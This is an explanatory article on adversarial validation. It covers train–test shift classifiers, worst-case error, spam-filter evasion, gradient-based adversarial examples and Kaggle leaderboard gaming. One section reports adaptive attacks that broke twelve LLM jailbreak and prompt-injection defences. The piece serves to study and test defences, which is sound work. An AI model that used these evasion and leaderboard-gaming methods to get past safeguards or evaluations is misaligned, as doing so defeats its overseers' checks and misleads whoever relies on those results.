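# Adversarial validation in machine learning: how models are tested against hostile inputs and hostile reviewers

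## What adversarial validation means

Adversarial validation means checking a machine learning model by having a person, a program or another model try to show that it fails. A model learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules a programmer wrote, so its faults seldom show in its code and testers have to search for them. The term covers three practices that developed largely separately.

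In data science contests, adversarial validation means training a small classifier to predict whether an example comes from the training data or the test data. Zając (2016), in *Adversarial Validation, Explained*, proposed it as a way to find training examples that resemble the test examples. The term also covers attacks on a model's inputs, in which a tester alters an image, rewords a message or writes a request to find a version the model handles wrongly. It also covers reviewers who try to refute a model's output, such as a proof or a piece of code, or its developer's claims about it. Some developers set out such claims in a safety case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

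In all of these, one party succeeds only by finding a failure, but what that party faces varies. The train–test classifier involves no malicious party. Nobody picked the test data to cause trouble, and the two sets may differ only because one is a year older. The classifier's name is somewhat accidental. Pan, Pham and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems*, trace it to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitation data and a second tries to tell it from real data. The train–test classifier keeps only the second network. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) warns against confusing it with the two-player training of those networks. Someone attacking a model's inputs, by contrast, watches what the model does and tries again. A reviewer's job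 is to find mistakes, though the reviewer may wish the author well.

### Data splits and the assumption behind them

Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the known ones. They use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, such as the size of the model or when to stop training. They leave the test set unused until the end, then use it for a final estimate of how well the model works. They keep the sets separate because a model can memorise its training examples, and because a developer who keeps the best of fifty versions has, to some degree, fitted that choice to the validation set.

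The error on unseen examples is a good estimate of the error on future ones only if the three sets and the data the model will be used on come from one probability distribution. This condition held in a contest on the website Kaggle that used customer data from the bank Santander. FastML's *Adversarial validation, part one* reports that a model combining many decision trees scored 75.32% in validation and 74.37% on the contest's final ranking. Pan and colleagues point out that when the distributions differ, the validation and test scores diverge. A difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift.

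Those percentages are values of ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Most classifiers give each example a score, and somebody then picks a threshold above which the answer is "yes". The curve plots the share of true positives against the share of false positives as the threshold moves. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

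$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s(X^{+}) > s(X^{-})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(X^{+}) = s(X^{-})\big)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $X^{+}$ a random positive example and $X^{-}$ a random negative one. Suppose three spam messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two legitimate ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The spam message scores higher in five of the six pairs of one spam and one legitimate message, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

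Unlike plain accuracy, AUC does not reward a classifier for always choosing the larger group. If a training set is nine times the size of the test set, a train–test classifier that always answers "training" is right 90% of the time, but its AUC is only 0.5. A poor score is a good sign here because, as Raschka (2024) explains in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, failure to separate the sets suggests that they are alike. On the Santander data, a simple classifier scored 49.82%, about what guessing would give. Across seven public datasets, Pan and colleagues got 49% on one and between 98% and 100% on the others.

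### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose that a mail filter is right about 99% of ordinary mail. One message in five is spam; the filter lets through 3% of the spam and blocks 0.5% of the legitimate mail, which makes 1% of errors overall. Let $D$ be the distribution of messages $x$ with their correct labels $y$, let $f$ be the filter, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average error is

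$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Now add a sender who has studied the filter and found a way of writing that gets past it every time. The filter fails on every message he writes. If he sends one message in a thousand, the average error rises from 1% to about 1.1%, a change that few people would notice. A test set from before he started contains none of his messages, and on it the filter is as good as ever. To capture what he can do, the formula has to let him choose:

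$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

The set $A(x)$ contains every version of $x$ that an attacker may put in its place. If spammers can rewrite all their messages as this sender does, but cannot alter legitimate mail, then all the spam gets through, and the same filter that scored 99% has a worst-case error of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.005, or 20.4%. If $A(x)$ contains only $x$, the two formulas give the same result.

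A random sample of mail is enough to estimate the average, but the maximum is much harder to estimate because nobody can try every $x'$. One failing input proves that the filter can fail, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that it can't, because a cleverer or longer search might have found one. Most of the difficulty of adversarial validation comes from this asymmetry.

*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) uses the phrase "adversarial validation" for a milder worst-case test, in which only the proportions of the classes may change. The experimenters train an image classifier, measure its errors on the validation set and limit how far the proportions may move from those in training. They then find the permitted mix that gives the highest error. A limit of zero keeps the training mix, while having no limit allows the worst mix possible. For the mail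 filter, a rise in spam from one-fifth to four-fifths of all mail would push the error from 1% to 2.5%, and all spam would push it to 3%. That is the maximum only if each message is still an ordinary one, so it doesn't cover a sender who has studied the filter.

### Threat models

The worst-case formula depends on what $A(x)$ contains. A tester defines this with a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attackers in much this way in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers or extract private information from it. With systems that generate text or images, an attacker may also want to get around the owner's limits on use. Some attackers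 can tamper with the training data, others with the model or its source code, and others only with the inputs to the finished product.

Attackers' knowledge of a model ranges from full access to query access. An attacker with full access ("white-box") knows the model's training data, design and parameters, and can work out how each change to an input will change the output. One with query access ("black-box") can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Query access is the more realistic assumption for a commercial service, and it would be enough for the sender in the mail example, who could open an account and send test messages to himself. Many cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the design but not the parameters.

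Vassilev and colleagues write that testing with full access shows how a system stands up to the worst adversary. They put adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, in the same category. Such testing is useful because a defence that relies on keeping its workings secret may soon fail.

Large language models, which generate text in reply to text, have their own vocabulary. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to make it act against its user's interests. (The taxonomy calls this the indirect form and lists injection by the user separately.) The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually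 the victim in a prompt injection, so a system may resist one and be vulnerable to the other. Red teaming is the organised search for such faults, by people or programs, so that developers can fix them.

### Counting successes

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. It sounds simpler than it is. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) counts responses, dividing those that break the rules by all those that a judge evaluated:

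$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{violating}}}{N_{\text{evaluated}}}$$

The benchmark reports this figure alongside the rate of unsafe answers to the same requests without any attack, since some systems misbehave unprovoked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that rates in jailbreak studies tend to count goals instead. A goal is one harmful request, and in many studies it counts as met if any of $K$ attempts succeeds. Such a rate takes the maximum over attempts for each goal, then averages over goals. It has the same form as the worst-case error, with $K$ attempts in place of everything an attacker could do.

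The number of tries can therefore matter more than the quality of the attack. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{K}$$

If each independent try has a $p$ = 1% chance of success, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of at least one success at about 60% after 90 tries. After 392 tries, it is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published method drew that many responses per request, while the method its inventors compared it with drew only one.

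Real attacks follow the formula only loosely. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, succeeded in coding environments 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The most likely reason for the gap is that some targets are much harder than others, so further attempts on them add little. Any of the reported rates would mislead a reader who did not know the number of attempts.

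A rate also depends on the judge, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded or an answer is right. Nguyen and colleagues ran one kind of attack on three models with 50 requests each. A judge that only looked for common refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%). A language model, which also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 only restated the request in English. That reading makes it fairly clear that the phrase-matching judge was counting non-answers as successes, which the disagreement between judges would not have shown by itself.

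Even a decent judge can distort a comparison. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate that a test reports on average is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because its mistakes lean in different directions, one system comes out at 46% and the other at 60%.

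### Outside testing and built-in scrutiny

Adversarial validation can take place outside a system or within it. In outside testing, the party or process that looks for failures is not part of the system under test. Even a developer's own red team does outside testing, though it may not be free to report what it finds. In built-in scrutiny, a critic, opponent, filter or checker is part of the system's training or operation. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a built-in arrangement for writing software, in which one language model writes the code, another reviews it, and a third challenges the review before the first changes anything.

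Built-in scrutiny can cover every answer a system gives, which is more than any outside tester could check. Its weakness is that the checker often resembles what it checks. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, the reviewing model usually comes from the same family as the model that did the work. It may then miss the same errors, or be swayed by the kind of argument that model is good at producing. Qiu and Gill saw a version of this when a model that criticised and revised its own code solved 77% of 105 programming problems, the same share as a model that did no checking. With the separate reviewer and critic, the figure was 87%.

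Some arrangements fall between the two. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a workflow for economic theory in which a second model's only task is to refute a proposed result. A claim is kept only if that model fails to refute it and a human confirms that the model has not missed something. In the worked example, the workflow eliminated three claims that the author had at first believed. Like a built-in critic, the second model is a fixed part of the process, but it did not produce the claim and a person checks its verdict. Red teaming can also change over time from an outside test into part of the system. If the developer trains the next version on the attacks that worked, those attacks can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

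## Attackers who know the defence, from spam filters to language models, 2004 to 2025

Spammers were among the earliest determined attackers of machine learning systems. By 2002 some mail filters learned from each user's mail which words were typical of spam and which of legitimate messages. The programmer Paul Graham, who had popularised such filters, argued that spammers could not easily beat them by adding innocent words, because the most useful words would be the names of a user's friends and terms from the user's work, which spammers had no way of finding out.

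Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks he had presented at a 2004 spam conference at MIT. Both targeted his own spam filter, POPFile. In the first, he added random words to a spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, a remote image in each message showed him whether it had been delivered, and he trained another filter on the results. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message delivered. The filter's decisions had revealed the information that Graham thought was safe. Graham-Cumming called this attack impractical, and users can stop it by blocking remote images, but the first test alone would have made the filter seem almost perfect.

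### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game between the filter and the sender. The sender turns a message $x$ into $A(x)$, the filter $C$ classifies the result, and each side has its own gains and costs. The sender's expected payoff is

$$U_A = \sum_{(x,y)} P(x,y)\,\big[\,u_A(C(A(x)),y) - W(x,A(x))\,\big]$$

Here $P(x,y)$ is the probability of a message $x$ with true label $y$, $u_A$ is the value of the filter's decision to the sender, and $W$ is the cost of the changes. The filter's payoff has a similar form. Changes have a cost because a message altered too much no longer sells the product, so a sensible sender disguises a message only when delivery is worth more than the disguise costs.

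The filter in their experiments was naive Bayes, a standard method that treats each word as separate evidence and adds the evidence up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{legit}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

A spam filter can add up a score for each word in a message and block the message if the total is above a threshold. A sender who knows the scores can add the words that lower the total most.

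Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The sender could add up to 20 words to each spam message. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the sender made any changes and all 481 afterwards. They then built a filter that, when a message looks legitimate, also accounts for which spam messages the sender would have turned into it and how likely those are. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the sender could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164.

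In these tests, however, the sender planned his changes against the ordinary filter and did not know about the new one. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds, in which the sender learned from the current filter's decisions. The new filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, a state in which neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. When the sender overused certain words, the filter began to treat them as signs of spam, so he dropped them. The filter then stopped treating them as signs of spam, and he used them again.

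Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers seldom have perfect knowledge of a filter, and asked how much they could learn by experiment. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit any other message to see what happens. The aim is to find the cheapest message that passes:

$$\mathrm{MAC}(c,a) = \min_{x:\,c(x)=0} a(x)$$

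The condition $c(x)=0$ means that filter $c$ lets message $x$ through. In the spam experiments, $a(x)$ is the number of words by which $x$ differs from the message the sender would most like to send. Checking whether a word can ever affect the filter's decision may take an impractical amount of computation, but the attacker doesn't need to know this about every word. For filters that add up word weights, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

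Lowd and Meek tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. Using a list of 1,000 common English words, the median attack on the naive Bayes filter changed 34 words and took about 25,000 queries. Against the maximum entropy filter, it changed 12 words and took about 10,000 queries. The worst result in any run needed 50% more changes than the minimum. These figures exclude the runs that failed to start, which were 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. Thousands of queries are a lot for one message, but Lowd and Meek expected that an attacker who knew more about spam filtering would need far fewer.

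### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers had faced the same question long before. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". This is a practical assumption because many people know how a widely used system works, and its owner can replace a leaked key much more easily than a leaked design.

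A learned filter has no exact equivalent of a cipher's secret key. In Graham's argument, each user's private vocabulary filled that role, but it was a poor substitute. A good cipher gives no hint that a guessed key is nearly right, while each decision a filter makes reveals a little about its weights.

Testing a defence against attackers who know how it works means using adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence. A static test set uses the same attacks on every defence. Results on it reflect how a defence copes with people who have never studied it, and developers can easily tune a defence to those attacks without meaning to.

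### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

The early spam studies dealt with filters that add up evidence from words, and many researchers hoped that more complicated models would be harder to evade. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper they first presented in 2013, gave a method that works on both kinds. Let $g(x)$ be the model's score, with positive scores meaning "malicious". Starting from a malicious input $x^0$, the attacker looks for the lowest score within a set distance:

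$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

The search uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each part of the input changes. The attacker keeps taking small steps in the direction that lowers the score until it stops falling. If a step goes beyond the permitted distance, the attacker moves back to the boundary before continuing. An attacker who can't see the model can train a substitute on similar data, labelled with the real model's decisions where possible, and attack that.

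Biggio and colleagues tried their method on detectors of malicious PDF files. An attacker can add content to such a file but cannot safely remove it. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), adding fewer than ten keywords could evade a linear detector. The same experiments gave the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors were also vulnerable.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in image recognition and introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ give image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$:

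$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values valid. For every image they tried, they found a version that looked almost the same but the network misclassified.

Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with random noise shows why nobody had noticed adversarial examples in ordinary testing. On handwritten digits, a typical adversarial pixel change of about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to people, yet accuracy was still 51%. A tester who used only random noise would have concluded that the classifier was very robust. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in small "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds.

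Some adversarial examples also fooled networks they were not designed for. Those designed for one digit classifier fooled a smaller network 20.3% of the time, while random noise larger than the adversarial changes caused no errors in either network. An attacker can therefore cause some errors in a model without seeing it.

Later researchers usually turned the problem around. They fixed the size of the change and looked for the one that does the most harm, as in the worst-case error of the previous section. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) writes this as

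$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, often all those that change each pixel by at most a bound $\varepsilon$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ must vary smoothly, because a loss that is always 0 or 1 has no slope to follow.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big)$$

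Every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the loss. The repeated version takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The operator $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest permitted point. Biggio and colleagues used a similar method but followed the gradient itself instead of its signs. Repeating the step takes more computing but usually finds a more harmful change.

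An attack can succeed with a single gradient step. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel in images of handwritten digits by at most 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

A linear model shows how small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. It answers "yes" if the score is above zero. An attacker who wants to lower the score moves each input by 0.01, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by

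$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

An input with a score of 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the answer changes to "no". If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the moves would cancel out. The standard deviation of the total change would be 0.1 × 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.03, so the deliberate change is about thirty times as large as a typical random one. With 10,000 input values, it would be a hundred times as large.

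Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason as linear models, because they behave almost linearly. That explanation is doubtful. If a network were linear around an image, the image and its adversarial version would lie in the same linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found many separate regions between the two, with more along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The attack works on both kinds of model, but the arithmetic is exact for a linear model and gives only a rough idea of what happens in a deep network.

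### How the testing rules developed

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that the research group Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. Some teams submitted programs that alter images, and others submitted classifiers designed to resist them. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), by the team that won both attack tracks, reports that the organisers supplied 5,000 images, limited each change to between 4 and 16 brightness levels out of 255, and ran every attack against every defence. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that its defence came first among 107 teams. The defences faced 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong label and 65 that aimed for a particular one.

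*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes two rules that favoured the defenders. The attack programs could not interact with the defences, and a defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks. The winning defence did very well on average, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% on some attacks. A real attacker who found one of those attacks would have no reason to use any other.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner identified another way for a weak defence to pass testing. Gradient attacks need a slope to follow. Rounding the inputs makes the slope zero almost everywhere, and adding randomness makes it unreliable, so the attack fails even though the harmful inputs still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they examined nine recent defences and found that seven depended on such effects. They defeated six of the seven completely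 and the other partly by using a smooth approximation of the obstructing step or averaging over the randomness.

In 2019 Carlini and eight colleagues turned this experience into a checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in which they advise testers to adapt their attacks to the defence and to look for signs that an attack isn't working properly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues still got past 13 published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although the inventors had tried to test them adaptively. No single attack worked on all of them, and Tramèr's team had to study each defence to find its weak point.

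Researchers also wanted a standard test so that they could compare results. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein created AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. One of them does not use gradients, which helps to catch defences that only hide their gradients. A classifier gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail. The same year, Croce and others set up RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Even a strong standard attack can miss a weakness in an unusual defence, so the organisers limit the kinds of model that can enter and also consider results from adaptive attacks.

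Taken together, this work suggests the following procedure for testing a defence:

1. State the threat model, and assume in it that the attacker knows how the defence works.
2. Measure how well the system handles ordinary inputs with the defence on. A filter that blocks everything will stop every attack.
3. Run strong existing attacks. If they succeed, the defence has already failed.
4. Work out what the defence depends on, and design an attack against that.
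5. Check the attack itself. Repeated steps should do at least as well as one, full access should do at least as well as queries, and a looser bound should never reduce success. With no bound at all, the attack should always succeed. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably faulty.
6. Increase the number of attempts and the computing until the success rate levels off, and report how much of each the test used.
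7. Count a target as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Do not average over attacks.
8. Read the apparent successes, because the judge may be wrong.
9. Publish the model and the code so that other people can try to break the defence.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most people testing defences for language models no longer followed these rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They found that developers usually tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with static test sets from earlier papers. Others used general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power and did not adapt them to the defence. The team considered this worse than the practice in image recognition ten years earlier.

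They chose 12 recent defences of four kinds: prompts that steer the model, training on attacks, separate filters, and tests that rely on a secret. They used four kinds of attack: gradient-based, reinforcement learning, search-based and human. In each, the attacker sees how the defended system responds and adjusts the next attempt. For each defence, they picked the methods they thought most likely to work and mostly followed the test set-up in the defence's original paper.

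The table gives the best automated results, with rates calculated per target rather than per attempt. In the reinforcement learning attack, for example, each test case got 32 sessions of five attempts, and each session was scored by its best attempt.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
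| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with a separate Google service | Above 90% |
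| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task again with a different request and compares the actions | 76%; 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out office tasks while reading material that may contain hidden instructions. The benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search-based attack succeeded on more than 95% of targets. Against MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate on the same benchmark rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The defences had not changed between the two tests, so the low figures came from weak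 attacks.

MELON is close to a direct test of Kerckhoffs's principle, because the defence relies on the attacker not knowing about a second, hidden run of the task. Secrecy helped a little, but the search-based attack still succeeded on 76% of targets when the attacker didn't know about the second run. The rate rose to 95% when the team gave the attacker full knowledge of the method and its code.

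The human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered various defences, models and tasks. Participants typed attempts into a web page and could see what the model did in response. Together they beat every challenge. On a selected group of scenarios, the search-based attack succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively 100%. Only one person in a large crowd had to succeed, so this doesn't mean a typical participant was better than the program. The contest also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but without the number of attempts, these totals don't show which defence was stronger.

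Programs that needed little computation had found weaknesses in image classifiers far better than people could. Language is harder for such programs, partly because words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable. Developers therefore had no reliable equivalent of AutoAttack for language. The team warned against using its own automated attacks as a standard to pass, because a defence could resist them and still be weak.

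The success rates are fairly trustworthy because the team checked every successful attack by hand, but it is less clear how far they apply to other systems. Nasr and colleagues chose the defences for variety rather than at random, and none of the defences works by restricting what a model can do after an attacker has deceived it. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have since overtaken. The set-ups also differed, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is the best of the twelve. The team saw some value in filters, which can stop unsophisticated attacks even if they don't stop determined ones.

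Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much time and computing it takes to break. That is their reply to the possible objection that the test was unfair because real attackers have limited amounts of both. They point out that security researchers normally assume a capable attacker, and that this assumption still allows defences that rely on computational difficulty. A good cipher is one example, because breaking it would take more computing than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day does not offer comparable protection.

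This is a good answer to a developer who claims that a defence is robust. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to install one, because a breakable defence can still be worthwhile if it raises an attacker's costs. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game gives up when a disguise costs more than delivery is worth. To apply that reasoning here, the company would need to know the cost of each successful attack with and without the defence, which cannot be worked out from success rates alone. But the contest suggests that the cost may not be very high, since participants competing for a share of $20,000 beat every challenge using only a web page and a text box.

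## Data science contests and the classifier that separates training from test data, from 2015

Contestants in a machine learning contest can learn about a hidden test set by submitting predictions and looking at their scores, much as spammers can learn about a filter by sending it messages and seeing which ones arrive.

Kaggle gives contestants a training set with the correct labels and a test set without them. Contestants can submit predictions many times, each time covering every test row. Kaggle divides the hidden labels at random into a public part and a private part, and doesn't reveal which rows are in which. It scores each submission on the public part straight away and shows the result on a public leaderboard. It keeps the private scores secret until the contest ends, then uses them to pick the winners.

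The private part is necessary because a test set gives a fair estimate only for models that were chosen without its help. For $k$ models fixed in advance and $n$ test rows, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard guarantee:

$$P\big(\text{some measured error is off by more than } \varepsilon\big) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 4,000 rows and 500 models, there is a 95% chance that all 500 measured error rates are within about 3.5 percentage points of the true ones. This guarantee no longer holds once a contestant uses earlier scores to design the next submission, because that submission contains some information about the hidden labels.

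### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Blum and Hardt use an attack that ignores the data to demonstrate the problem. Suppose the contest asks for a yes-or-no answer for each row.

1. Toss a coin for every row, submit the resulting list and note its public score.
2. Do this $k$ times.
3. Keep the submissions that got at least half of the public rows right, and discard the others.
4. For each row, take the majority answer among the submissions kept. Submit the list of majority answers.

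With 4,000 public rows, a random submission gets 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The submissions that survive step 3 get about 50.6% right. That small advantage is pure luck, but all of them have it on the same public rows, so the vote adds it up. The expected public accuracy of the final list is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. After 500 random submissions, the final list gets about 57.9% of the public rows right, and after 2,000 it gets about 65.5%. It still gets only half of the private rows right, because the public scores contain no information about the private labels. The gain of 7.9 points from 500 submissions is more than twice the 3.5 points that the guarantee allows for models fixed in advance.

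Kaggle limits how often people can submit and rounds the scores, usually to five decimal places. The submission limit helps, but rounding does very little. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as the scores are accurate to within $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of public rows. For 4,000 rows, that is about 0.016. Rounding to five places would interfere only with more than ten billion public rows.

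A contestant can also start from two reasonable models instead of coin tosses and look for mixtures of their predictions that happen to score well. *The Leaderboard Problem*, a computational notebook, simulates this for the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest to predict hospital stays. About 700 simulated submissions, close to the 671 that one real team made, reduced the error from 0.462 to 0.452. That would have moved an entry from 146th place to 6th on the public leaderboard.

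The exact places don't mean much, because the notebook uses invented labels that fit a few benchmark scores from Kaggle. It also seems to treat Kaggle's score for an all-zero entry as an average, when it is the square root of one. As a result, about 9% of the simulated patients go to hospital, while the same method with the correct figure gives about 18%.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on rows for which they never received a score. Kaggle's private leaderboard does this, so contestants cannot win a prize with the voting attack. But this protection works only while the private labels stay secret. Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Kaggle disqualified the winners of a $10,000 contest who had copied test data from a pet adoption website.

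### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted the public leaderboard to be accurate too. Under their rule, the Ladder, a contestant sees a new score only if it beats the old one by a clear margin. Let $R_S(f_t)$ be the error of submission $t$ on the public rows and $\eta$ the margin. The leaderboard shows

$$R_t=\begin{cases}R_S(f_t)\text{ rounded to a multiple of }\eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t)<R_{t-1}-\eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

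Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a contestant's first submission has an error of 0.412. The leaderboard shows 0.41. A second submission has an error of 0.405, which is better by less than the margin, so the leaderboard still shows 0.41. A third has an error of 0.392, and the leaderboard changes to 0.39. The contestant never finds out whether the second submission was slightly better or much worse than the first.

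This defeats the voting attack because the attack depends on knowing which random lists scored slightly better by chance. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the displayed score can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, however many submissions there are. The contestant's next submission depends on what the leaderboard has shown, so limiting the number of possible leaderboard histories also limits the number of possible submissions, and the standard guarantee can cover them all.

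Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the displayed score is very likely to differ from the true error of the best submission so far by at most an amount of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

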